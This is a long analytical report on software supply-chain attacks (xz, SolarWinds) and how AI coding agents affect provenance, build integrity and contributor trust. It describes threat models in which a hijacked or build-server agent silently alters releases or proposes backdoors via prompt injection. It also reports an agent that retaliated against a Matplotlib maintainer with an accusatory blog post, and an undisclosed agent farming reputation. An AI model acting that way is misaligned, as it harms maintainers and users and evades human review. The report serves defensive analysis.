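On 15 April 2021 the US government formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, for the SolarWinds compromise. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) reports that US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in that attribution. It also announces the expulsion of ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission and sanctions on six Russian technology companies that support Russian intelligence. These measures also responded to other Russian actions. Britain backed the attribution, while the European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*. Russian officials had disputed early reports of their government's involvement.

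The White House statement gives no evidence for the attribution, and in early 2021 neither CrowdStrike nor SolarWinds would name a country. But FireEye's observations point to a spy agency. Mandia describes intruders who went after specific people and information, as if they had a list, rather than grabbing whatever they could find. Together with the agencies' confidence, this makes the case that a state was responsible much stronger than it is for xz.

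### The SEC's case against the company

The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023. It accused them of misleading investors by claiming good security practices while staff privately described bad ones. The SEC quoted an October 2018 internal presentation in which Brown wrote that the company's critical assets were "in a very vulnerable state". It also argued that the claims would have broken the law even if nobody had attacked the company.

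In July 2024 a federal judge threw out most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, finding that the charges "impermissibly rely on hindsight and speculation", as The Record reports. A year later, the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle the rest. On 20 November 2025 they jointly asked to end the case with prejudice, which bars the SEC from bringing the same claims again. The court agreed, according to NYU SEED, a New York University database of enforcement cases. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion", and McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing doesn't address what changed after the settlement. The lawyers Tannenbaum and Rudawski (2025) call the decision a U-turn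 in *SolarWinds Dismissed*.

The case ended without a trial, so no court decided whether the SEC's account of what happened inside SolarWinds was accurate. The company went a bit far in calling the result a vindication, and the messages the SEC quoted may still be a fair picture of its security. Ramakrishna argued that any company would struggle to defend itself against a state using all its resources. That is plausible for SUNSPOT, which was new and carefully made, but less convincing for the break-in if the SEC is right that an engineer had warned about the way in seven months earlier.

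### A trusted person and a trusted machine

Lasse Collin let Jia Tan, the xz attacker, change the code and publish releases because Jia Tan had done good work. The SolarWinds intruders didn't need anyone to trust them, because developers already trusted the build machine to compile the code they had written, and customers trusted whatever SolarWinds signed. Vetting every developer or requiring a second reviewer for every commit wouldn't have stopped SUNSPOT, though a second reviewer might have made things harder for Jia Tan.

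In both attacks, comparing the release with the source could have exposed the tampering. But most of the xz backdoor was in the repository, where Collin could examine it afterwards. SUNSPOT left nothing in SolarWinds' repository, so investigators had to reconstruct the attack from the build server.

An AI agent that can edit files on the machine that builds releases could do what SUNSPOT did and change the code after the machine fetches it but before the compiler reads it. The change would end up in the signed product without a commit or pull request, so people who carefully review all of the agent's pull requests would never see it.

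A coding agent would also need less stealth than SUNSPOT, which had to hide because no legitimate program had any reason to rewrite Orion's source code during a build. For an agent asked to fix a failing build, such edits are ordinary work. An outsider who hijacked such an agent through prompt injection could start with much of the access and knowledge that the SolarWinds intruders spent at least nine months acquiring.

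An agent could also make a product differ from its source without any attacker, by fixing an error directly on the build machine and never committing the fix. That mismatch would probably be harmless, but if this happens often, people will get used to mismatches and may ignore one caused by an attack.

How much of this applies depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that only runs tests on a throwaway copy of the code can't alter a release this way. Ramakrishna's list of SolarWinds' repairs includes giving accounts the least access they need. For agents, the simplest way to do that is probably to let them propose changes and run trial builds, but build the release from the merged code on a machine they can't reach. Parallel builds like SolarWinds' would also help if the environments stay independent. If one agent maintains all three environments, an attacker only has to hijack that agent.

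## What can provenance records prove about code that an agent wrote?

Each kind of provenance record covers only part of the path from a commit to a user's machine, and none helps unless somebody checks it.

### Signed commits

Git, the program most projects use to track changes, lets an author sign a commit with a private key. The signature covers the files, the commit message and the link to the previous commit, so nobody can alter them afterwards without invalidating the signature. A hosting site such as GitHub checks the signature against the keys its users have registered and labels the commit "Verified" if it finds a match. Other developers then know that someone with access to that account's key made this exact commit.

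The author's name on a commit is just text. Signing the commit with a key addresses this problem, but anybody can create a key. SLSA doesn't ask for legal names, because open-source projects tend to care more about how an account has behaved over time. Judging accounts this way is fair to honest volunteers who want privacy, but it is also how Jia Tan, whose real identity is still unknown, came to run xz's releases.

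SLSA version 1.2 has four levels for source code. Level 1 requires only version control. Level 2 also requires the hosting site to preserve the full history and issue a record of who made each change and when. Level 3 adds rules that the site enforces automatically, and Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, such as the main copy of the code.

### Build attestations

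A build attestation records how a file was built. It identifies the file by a digital fingerprint and lists the build service, the process and the source, usually down to the exact commit. A user, or a registry acting for its users, can compare these details with those expected for an official release.

SLSA also has levels for builds. At Level 1 the attestation only has to exist, and SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". At Level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs the attestation, so a file that someone changes after the build will no longer match the attestation. Level 3 covers tampering during the build. The service has to stop builds from affecting one another and keep its signing key away from the commands that a project runs while building.

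The project still chooses those commands. If one of them runs an AI agent that edits the source code mid-build, as SUNSPOT did, a Level 3 service would still issue a correct attestation, because it ran the official process on the official commit. An early draft of SLSA had a further build level that called for reproducible builds, which would help here, but version 1.2 lists that only as a possible future addition.

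A build level also covers only the product itself, not its dependencies, so a Level 3 product can contain a library with no attestation. SLSA limits the level this way because hardly anyone could start if every dependency had to reach the same level first.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same inputs always produce the same file, bit for bit. Outsiders can then rebuild the software and compare the results without trusting the publisher's build machine. SolarWinds applies the same principle internally with its three parallel builds.

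SLSA treats independent rebuilding as one option among several, because some software is hard to build identically twice and few vendors will give outsiders their source code. The people rebuilding also have to be independent of each other. If they all use the same build software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can compromise every copy.

### Sigstore and trusted publishing

Ordinary signing keys last for years, and people lose them or let them leak. Sigstore, a free signing service, uses keys that last only minutes. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account. The developer signs the file and throws the key away. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log called Rekor, where anyone can look it up. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites research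 finding that this makes keys much less of a burden and signatures easier to audit. If a thief signs a release with a maintainer's account, the maintainer can find the entry only by checking the log.

Trusted publishing applies the same idea to uploads. A maintainer tells a registry which repository and automated workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, the hosting site gives it a signed token that identifies the run. The registry accepts the upload if the token matches the maintainer's settings, so the project doesn't need to store a password or key that somebody could steal. npm has offered this to everyone since July 2025, and PyPI and RubyGems (a registry for Ruby) also offer it.

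Some packages published to npm through trusted publishing have no attestation, the cryptographic proof of where and how a package was built. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) promised users this proof for each package published this way, but according to npm's *Trusted publishers*, packages from private repositories or from the build service CircleCI get none, and maintainers can switch attestations off. A missing attestation is therefore weak evidence of an attack. npm also still accepts uploads made with older, long-lived tokens unless the maintainer disables them.

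### Lists of components

SLSA compares a software bill of materials (SBOM) to the ingredients label on food, and provenance to the safety rules that make the label believable. One official told Hamer and colleagues about asking a vendor for its source code and producing the SBOM independently. That is about as trustworthy as an SBOM can get, but it requires access that most customers will never have.

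These lists are most useful after someone has found a problem. Enyedi cites a study that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on xz, directly or through other packages, which is too many for any company to trace by hand on the day a problem is announced.

### Four attacks against six controls

The table applies these controls to four attacks, two real and two hypothetical. In one hypothetical attack, an outsider uses prompt injection to hijack a project's own agent, which then proposes a backdoor. In the other, a stranger with a new account proposes one directly. In both, a maintainer merges the change and the project releases it as usual. The verdicts optimistically assume that the project uses each control properly and that somebody checks the results.

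| Control | xz | SolarWinds | Hijacked agent | Unknown account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commits | Passed. Jia Tan had a valid key. | Passed. The intruders made no commit. | Passed. The agent signs as usual, though its own key would help find its other commits later. | Passed. Anyone can create a key. |
| Build attestation (Level 3) | Stopped, if distributions had insisted on archives built from the repository. The altered build script wasn't there. | Probably stopped. An isolated build is much harder to tamper with. | Passed. The service correctly builds the merged backdoor. | Passed, for the same reason. |
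| Sigstore's log | Passed. A real maintainer signed the release. | Passed. SolarWinds itself signed the product. | Passed. The project signs its own release. | Passed. The stranger never signs the release. |
| Trusted publishing | Stopped, if the project had also banned manual uploads. Jia Tan built the archives personally. | Passed. The compromised machine would have been the authorised publisher. | Passed. The approved workflow publishes merged code. | Passed, for the same reason. |
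| Reproducible builds | Exposed, if people rebuilt from the repository. Rebuilding from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor. | Exposed. A clean rebuild would have differed. | Passed. Every rebuild contains the backdoor. | Passed. Every rebuild matches. |
| SBOM | Passed. It would help find affected products afterwards. | Passed. The backdoor was inside SolarWinds' own component. | Passed, unless the backdoor comes in as a new dependency. | Passed, with the same exception. |

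The controls on building and publishing work well against the xz and SolarWinds attacks because in both cases the released file didn't match the source. They would not detect a backdoor that a maintainer had merged, because the release would then match the source.

"Stopped" also means only that the control would have stopped the attack as it happened. Jia Tan could have put the altered build script in the repository and hoped that Lasse Collin would miss it, as he apparently missed the stray character that disabled Landlock. That might have worked, though it would have been riskier because more people read repositories than archives.

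The xz case also depends on what counts as source code. Many distributions treated the release archive as the source and built from it. SLSA defines source as something people wrote or reviewed directly, and classes an archive of source files as a package because somebody had to produce it from something else. A distribution that applied this definition would have wanted provenance for the xz archive, and Jia Tan had none that matched the repository.

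The two-person review at Source Level 4 is the only SLSA requirement with much chance of stopping a hijacked agent or an unknown account. Its value depends on how carefully the second person reads the code.

### Valid records on malicious packages

Attackers have already released malicious packages with valid provenance. On 1 June 2026, they released more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a worm that steals passwords and keys. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to run a fake release workflow. npm's trusted publishing accepted the packages, which carried valid SLSA provenance, and the rules protecting the project's main branch did not apply. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of a tool for JavaScript developers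 that attackers published in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another case in September.

Trusted publishing removes the long-lived passwords that attackers used to steal, and the Red Hat attackers had to take over an account instead. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland goes too far when it calls trusted publishing a "risky illusion" for checking who published a package but not whether that person meant to. The provenance of the Red Hat packages may even have contained a clue, since the attackers ran the workflow from temporary branches. A stricter check that accepted releases only from the official branch would probably have rejected those packages.

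But the newsletter is right about intent. A stricter check wouldn't help if the attacker could get a change merged into the official branch. Officials at the meeting that Hamer and colleagues describe thought that even reading the code often wouldn't show whether a flaw was deliberate, because someone who plants a common programming mistake can claim it was an accident. One official said that, just as a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food, a vendor's assurances about secure development don't guarantee safe software.

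npm now has a feature that comes closer to checking intent. A maintainer can set trusted publishing so that the workflow only submits a release, which then waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. The workflow's own token can't give that approval. This would be a good default for projects that let agents into their build pipelines, because a hijacked agent could prepare a bad release but couldn't publish it alone. The maintainer would still have to look before approving.

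### How agents sign their work

On a developer's laptop, a coding agent usually commits through the developer's own copy of Git. If the developer has set up automatic signing, Git signs the agent's commits with the developer's key, and GitHub labels them "Verified", just as it does the developer's own commits. Commits from an agent that runs on a vendor's servers under its own bot account are easier to trace, because the hosting site can tie them to the bot.

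Some tools also credit themselves in the commit message. Claude Code, for example, adds a line naming Claude as co-author unless the user turns this off. Anyone can delete such a line or add a false one, so a signature on the commit proves only that the key holder signed it with the line included. Some projects ask contributors to disclose AI help, but they mostly have to trust what contributors tell them.

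This makes it harder to work out how an attack happened. If a signed commit contains a backdoor, the developer may have written it, a thief may have stolen the key, or the developer's agent may have written it because of something it read. Jia Tan's weeks of emails about the supposed fixes made a hacked account look unlikely. Today an attacker in Jia Tan's position could blame a hijacked agent, and the signature wouldn't disprove it. The signature also wouldn't help an honest developer prove that their agent really was hijacked.

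SLSA's review rules also fit agents awkwardly. Source Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to a change, and the author counts as one of them, so a trusted developer's change needs only one reviewer. An agent isn't a person, so a change it submits under its own account needs two human reviewers. If the developer submits the same code under their own name, one is enough. Developers who are open about using an agent therefore create more work for their colleagues, and some will presumably choose not to disclose it.

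A project can exempt an agent from review by treating it as a "trusted robot." SLSA defines one as automation whose identity and code no single party can influence, and its examples are simple tools like Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates. A coding agent might technically meet this definition, but the exemption would be a bad idea for any agent that reads text from strangers, because prompt injection changes what an agent does without changing its code.

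### Records of models, prompts and sessions

Several companies want to record more than the author's name. In January 2026 Cursor published a draft format called Agent Trace, which links ranges of lines in a file to the model and conversation that produced them. The following month, a startup called Entire released a tool that saves an agent's prompts and transcript with the commit.

Provenance records that include the agent's transcript would help investigators. If hidden instructions in a bug report had hijacked a project's agent, the transcript would probably contain them.

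The user's own machine usually writes the provenance record, so a malicious developer could edit it or leave it out. SLSA Level 2 solves the same problem for builds by requiring the build service, rather than the person who ordered the build, to produce and sign the provenance. An AI company could similarly sign a statement that a given model produced a given piece of text. Then a developer couldn't invent a session, though they could still change the code afterwards or hide the session.

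Nobody could check an agent's provenance records by repeating the work, because a model given the same prompt twice often writes different code. There is therefore no close equivalent of a reproducible build. Transcripts also tend to include passwords, private code and customers' data, so companies have good reason not to publish them.

Enyedi would rather control what agents build with. Both developers and agents would assemble software from libraries of components that people have reviewed and certified, with strong provenance. An agent that could install only certified packages would choose to run less code from strangers. But Enyedi's comparison table rates the proposal "Strong" on provenance and certification alongside existing systems, although it is still only a design. It also needs many careful human reviewers, whom open source already lacks. xz would surely have qualified for certification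 in 2022, and the reviewers would then have had to catch the malicious release in 2024.

### The npm flaw of October 2026

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. Until a trusted repository had published the package at least once, npm identified the repository only by its name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository before then, a stranger who took over the old name could publish new versions of the maintainer's package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) quotes Bloom's researcher Golan Myers, who compared the flaw to a lock that checks the address on the door instead of who owns the house.

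Bloom tested the attack on its own package and repositories and confirmed that it worked. The resulting release had a valid attestation naming the impostor's repository, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). Since that repository had the name the maintainer originally gave to npm, even a user who compared the names might have accepted the release.

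Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million monthly downloads in total. That averages several hundred downloads each, so most of the packages were minor. Bloom says its count excludes popular repository names that GitHub has retired to prevent reuse. Myers said nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

GitHub, which owns npm, responded slowly. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later, but Bloom says it heard nothing after 8 July despite six follow-ups. On 2 October GitHub announced that a new trusted-publishing setup would expire after 48 hours unless the project used it to publish. Publishing ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub could have anticipated the flaw, because in April GitHub (2026) had described the same weakness in the tokens that let its workflows log in to cloud services, and announced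 that it would add permanent numbers to those tokens.

Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because agents install so many packages. It estimates that they install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026) adds in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. Exposed packages weren't necessarily malicious, and Bloom has a commercial interest in impressing customers, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Bloom's general point is still reasonable, because the more packages agents install without a person looking, the more users depend on automatic checks like the one that failed here.

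### What the law requires

US federal policy has gone back and forth. In May 2021, five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. In 2022, White House memorandum M-22-18 required companies that sell software to federal agencies to attest that they follow a set of secure development practices. Companies vouched for themselves on a standard form.

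In January 2025, Executive Order 14144 called for attestations that computers could check, including evidence of provenance. Executive Order 14306 dropped that requirement in June, and officials told Hamer and colleagues that nobody had thought the requirement through properly. The standard form remained mandatory until January 2026, when the White House budget office withdrew M-22-18 in a new memorandum, M-26-05. Each agency now decides what evidence to ask for. It may still ask for the form or an SBOM, but no government-wide rule requires vendors to supply either.

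Agencies may find that hard to enforce. Hamer and colleagues describe Executive Order 14028 as requiring a complete SBOM from anyone who sells software to the government. But officials at the same meeting complained that vendors refused to provide one because no direct requirement existed. Large agencies could use their buying power to insist on an SBOM, but smaller ones often couldn't. The officials described this in 2025, when the government-wide rules were stricter than they are now.

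The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. If a company in SolarWinds' position today knew that someone had compromised its product, it could not wait for a second customer to complain before reporting it. The duty would not have applied to the Justice Department's report in May 2020, though, because SolarWinds hadn't yet found the cause.

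Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to take due care when they use other people's components, including open-source ones, and draw up an SBOM for each product, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Volunteers who publish free software without a commercial purpose are exempt, so the companies that build a library like xz into their products are responsible for checking it. But the SBOM only has to list a product's direct dependencies. xz usually gets into a product through other packages, so an SBOM that meets the legal minimum could easily omit it.

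## On what grounds can a project trust an agent as a contributor?

A provenance record can tie a commit to an account, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust whoever is behind the account. Some officials at the meeting that Hamer and colleagues describe thought that open source and business approach trust in opposite ways. A company that buys software knows who the vendor is but can't see how the software was written, whereas anyone can watch open source work happen, often without knowing who is doing it.

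Maintainers judge strangers by their past work, whether they keep the same name, and who vouches for them. Building that record used to take a long time, which deterred people who weren't serious. Projects also want someone who will answer for a change if it goes wrong. Jia Tan, the xz attacker, seemed to offer all of this, and coding agents now make most of it easier to provide.

### A record of useful work

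Ghostty, a terminal program, promoted its first new maintainers soon after its public release. Its founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, said each had dozens of merged pull requests, had been active for months, and had been kind and helpful to others. This is a sensible standard, but Jia Tan would have done well by it too.

A merged pull request used to be evidence that the contributor could write decent code and cared enough about the project to spend free time on it. When an agent did the work, the merged pull request is still evidence that the code was decent, but it shows very little about how much anyone cares about the project.

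The best-known agent to collect such a record used the name Kai Gritun. The account appeared on GitHub on 1 February 2026 and within days had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, according to a CSO Online article that longform.social reposted. Projects had accepted 23 of its commits across 22 repositories. It had approached some widely used JavaScript projects, including the build tool Nx.

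The account's GitHub profile didn't show that it belonged to an AI agent. The agent disclosed this in an email to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for the security company Socket. It introduced itself as an autonomous agent with "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", a popular program for running personal AI agents, and offered to work on PouchDB's open issues.

Socket called this reputation farming and warned that somebody could prepare a supply-chain attack the same way. It didn't show that this account was preparing one. The merged code was harmless and had passed human review. The account also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, so its operator may just have wanted customers. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks and has a reason to stress the danger, but it is right that the account's history looks the same whether the operator wanted customers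 or was preparing an attack.

A careful maintainer could still have seen that the record was thin. It averaged about one commit per project, whereas Jia Tan worked on xz for two years. Merged work on OpenClaw is also weaker evidence about a contributor than merged work elsewhere. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral* describes maintainers who look for promising ideas in imperfect contributions and often rewrite or finish the code themselves.

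Maintainers can know more about an agent's competence than about a human newcomer's, because thousands of projects use the same few models. They can learn from other people's experience how well Claude Code or Codex handles a certain kind of task, but not whether the person running a particular agent is honest.

### A stable identity

*The Two-Class Problem of AI Contributors*, a post by the agent account kai-familiar, argues for trusting some agents by name. It accepts that projects should give anonymous, one-off AI contributions low priority, much as spam filters treat unsigned email. But it argues that projects should treat persistent agents differently because they have a reputation to lose. These agents sign their work with a key, respond to reviewers, and come back with a fourth pull request after a project has merged the first three.

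An agent that answers review comments is more useful than one that disappears, but its account key shows only that the same party controls the account. People's habits and values tend to change slowly, so a person's conduct last year is a fair guide to their conduct this year. An agent's conduct depends on its model, its instructions and what it has just read. The operator can replace the model or the instructions overnight and keep the name, and a prompt injection can change the agent's behaviour for a single session. The fear of losing a reputation is also a weak restraint if the operator can easily build another.

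When an agent works through a developer's own account, the name and the record are real, but the developer may have built that record by writing code by hand, which they no longer do.

Officials told Hamer and colleagues that some organisations go further and check the identity of every maintainer whose software they use. Supporters argued that without such checks, attackers can easily use sockpuppets. An identity check would have hindered Jia Tan, although a spy agency could probably supply a convincing person and identity papers. Identity checks would also drive away honest volunteers who want privacy, and they wouldn't reveal anything about the agent on a volunteer's laptop.

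### Endorsement by others

Jia Tan had both fake and genuine supporters. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records that on 22 June 2022 Jigar Kumar, a probable sockpuppet, asked on the mailing list why Jia Tan couldn't commit a patch directly. Lasse Collin's praise a week later was genuine, and he had worked with Jia Tan closely enough to have an informed opinion.

That endorsement nearly carried over to the Linux kernel, a much more important project. On 20 March 2024, nine days before the backdoor became public, Collin sent the kernel developers patches that listed Jia Tan alongside him as a maintainer of the kernel's xz code. Cox, who compiled the timeline, sees no sign that Collin meant harm, but notes that the position would have given Jia Tan useful leverage later.

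Agents make endorsements from strangers much less valuable, because one operator can now easily speak through many accounts. In a case described later, an agent vouched for itself under a second name. An endorsement still has value if it comes from a known person who has worked with the contributor and would be embarrassed to be wrong. Collin fitted that description, though, so even a good endorsement can't prove that a contributor is trustworthy.

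### The cost of building trust

Hashimoto writes in *Vouch*, his description of a trust system he released in February 2026, that for more than 20 years the effort of contributing filtered contributors to his projects well enough. People had to understand the code, make a change and submit it, which kept out many who were unqualified. AI tools removed this unplanned barrier.

The work needed to earn a project's trust didn't stop Jia Tan, who took about 14 months to get from a first patch to direct access and another 14 to plant the xz backdoor. But it probably limited how many such attacks anyone could run at once. The strangers who approached OpenJS in 2024 had done little work for the project they wanted to run, which made them easier to refuse. Similar strangers could use agents to build up a respectable list of fixes before asking.

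The biggest change agents bring to contributor trust may be in the number of attacks. If agents can do patient, useful work with little human effort, more attackers can try Jia Tan's approach on more projects, even if the agents are no more convincing than Jia Tan was.

The effort that contributing used to take kept out honest people too. Vincent Koc, an OpenClaw maintainer, told GitHub that a good proportion of the first-time pull requests the project merged came from non-developers with a specific problem to solve. Any project that makes contributing hard again will lose some of these people.

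### Someone who answers for the change

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Willison (2026) judged that the change was clearly AI-generated and that the account was an agent running on OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project wasn't accepting AI submissions of this kind, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

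A human contributor who did this under a real name would risk their reputation and perhaps their job. The account risked very little, and Shambaugh had no obvious person to complain to. So it makes sense for projects to insist on a human who takes responsibility. Agents can produce patches under any number of names, but they don't make it much easier to pose as a known engineer with colleagues and an employer.

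However, responsibility deters only people who can be traced. Jia Tan openly signed both backdoored releases of xz, but nobody has publicly identified the person behind the name. Responsibility also applies only after the fact. If an outsider hijacks an honest developer's agent, the project will know whom to ask about the backdoor, but users may already have installed it.

### Responsibility and labels in Linux and Fedora

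The Linux kernel accepts AI-generated code only if a human takes full responsibility for it. Sasha Levin pushed for a written agreement at the kernel developers' 2025 summit, and the resulting policy appeared with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Every kernel patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Only a human may add that line, and that person must also review all the AI-generated code.

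The policy also called for an "Assisted-by" label that named the AI tool and the model. In July, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the label because many people ignored it, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody was sure what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that he wanted to know when a patch came from a language model so that he could review it accordingly. He wrote that if contributors lied about it, "that's on them".

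Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a compromise that shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", which names no product. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing the labels from patches before accepting them. The kernel adopted the short version, but it didn't last long either.

In October, Levin proposed removing the AI disclosure label. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 had the label. According to a message in the July debate, the share was about 5% early in the previous version. But developers believed that actual AI use was much higher. Many contributors hadn't heard of the labeling rule and others deliberately ignored it, so a missing label didn't show that a commit was made without AI. Kroah-Hartman now agreed to drop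 the label.

By November, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer included the label. It still includes the rule on human responsibility, and an assistant that finds a bug must leave the report for a person to review and send. The separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still cover disclosure for any patch in which a tool created a meaningful amount of the content. Maintainers also want contributors to use the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, to explain how they made the patches.

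LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects turn up, nobody will readily know whether AI wrote the code. That is a loss, because a cover letter, unlike a commit label, doesn't become part of the code's history. But most AI users probably left the label off, so it couldn't have been a reliable record of which code AI wrote.

Fedora, another Linux project, also relies on responsibility and disclosure. Under the policy its council approved in October 2025, contributors may use AI but remain accountable for everything they submit, and they must disclose when a significant part of a submission comes unchanged from a tool. Fedora also forbids using AI as the final judge of a contribution or of a person's standing in the community. Humans therefore still decide whom to promote, although a human also made the decision to promote the attacker at xz.

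Neither policy would have stopped Jia Tan. Someone who invents a harmless reason for replacing a malicious file would also sign a form or leave off a label. The kernel's sign-off is meant to cover the right to submit code, not the submitter's intentions. Disclosure is more useful for honest contributors. If a developer says that an agent wrote a patch, a reviewer can ask what the agent had access to and look harder for changes that nobody requested.

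### Bans

Gentoo's council voted in April 2024 to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, a free operating system, began to presume that AI-generated code is "tainted", meaning that its licence may be unclear. NetBSD developers need written approval from the core team before they commit any. Keeping out backdoors was not the main aim of either policy.

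The usual objection to a ban is that nobody can enforce it. In 2025, kernel developer Kees Cook argued that a ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", according to the Linux news site LWN. Another kernel developer said disclosure rules have the same problem, because contributors can deny using AI even when a submission shows every sign of it, and maintainers have no definite proof. Most agents now work through a developer's own account, which makes proof even harder to find.

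Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejects such restrictions on principle. He suggested sarcastically that the kernel should also forbid compilers, so that developers would have to prove they understood their programs by writing them in machine code. He cares whether developers understand their code. That standard is fair, but a maintainer can't easily check it either, especially if the contributor's agent can also answer the reviewer's questions.

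Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, defended clear rules on AI even if some people break them. His argument is stronger than Torvalds allows. Most contributors aren't trying to deceive anyone and will probably follow a rule they know about. A ban also lets a maintainer refuse an obvious agent without a long debate about the code, as Shambaugh did at Matplotlib, though the blog post about him still followed.

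A ban on agents would do very little to stop an attacker. Jia Tan won Collin's trust before capable coding agents existed, and an attacker who used one today would presumably hide it. But if contributors largely obeyed the ban, it would reduce the risk that an outsider backdoors the project by hijacking an honest contributor's agent.

### Vouching

Hashimoto's Vouch is meant to replace the lost barrier with explicit trust. A project keeps a public text file of people whom its trusted members have vouched for, and it can automatically close pull requests from anyone else. Members can also "denounce" someone, which blocks that person, and can record why. Each project decides whom to vouch for and what a vouched person may do. A project can also use other projects' lists, so that someone trusted by one project is automatically trusted by another. Ghostty uses the system, which Hashimoto calls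 experimental.

Outsiders quickly built on the public lists. In *Show HN*, rosslazer presented a website that collects the lists from across GitHub and gives each person a score, with more weight for vouches from popular projects. The next step, rosslazer wrote, would be to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically.

The main objection to Vouch is that it shuts out newcomers, since people usually earn trust in open source by contributing. gu-log's *The Father of Terraform Fights Back* (2026) calls this the sharpest question and notes that Hashimoto didn't answer it directly but left the standard to each project. One project might expect three months of participation, while another might need only one maintainer who knows the person. It's FOSS quotes him as saying that getting vouched need not be difficult. But an agent's operator can also meet an easy standard, and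 raising it would deter beginners with no contacts, among others. Requiring a short introduction is probably enough to stop the careless mass submissions Hashimoto built Vouch to block, but it is a poor way to screen out a patient attacker.

If xz had required vouching for its mailing list as well as for code, Kumar and Dennis Ens might never have been able to pressure Collin. But real users with complaints would also have needed someone to vouch for them. Jia Tan would have had no trouble, because Collin would gladly have vouched for his most helpful contributor. Other projects that read xz's list of vouched contributors would then have trusted Jia Tan automatically, as the kernel project nearly did by hand. After the backdoor was discovered, a shared denouncement could have warned all of them within minutes.

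Vouch, like the bans and labels, mainly affects who may contribute and on what terms. But Jia Tan did the damage by acting alone, with the power to merge code and publish releases. A project could respond faster to contributors with good records while still reviewing their work, and the same rule would work for a volunteer, an agent, or a volunteer using an agent.

Judging agents by the code they commit would need more reviewers, however. One official told Hamer and colleagues that nobody is really looking at open-source code, so projects have to examine either who is committing or what they commit. Agents make the committer's identity less informative, which leaves more work for whoever reads the code.

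## Do agents lighten or add to maintainers' work?

An agent can write a change in minutes, but a maintainer still needs about as long as before to review it. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* gives this as the reason for the pull request limits it introduced in June 2026. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023, and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026.

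Agent code can also be more tiring to read, because nobody can explain why it looks the way it does. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) quotes a developer who felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after spending twice as long writing code. The paper draws on online posts, some of which may be AI-written, so it's better evidence of what developers complain about than of how common the problem is.

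Whether an agent lightens or adds to a maintainer's work depends a lot on whose agent it is. A developer who runs an agent on their own project picks the task and can throw the result away, but a maintainer who gets a pull request from a stranger's agent didn't ask for it and still has to deal with it.

### How agents' pull requests fare

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, which tells cloud services what servers, networks and permissions to set up. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests in which only the commits showed traces of an agent, against 78.9% of human ones. Within the same repository, however, the merge rate for these agent pull requests was 4 percentage points lower than for human ones. Agents are apparently more common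 in projects that merge nearly everything, which raises their overall merge rate.

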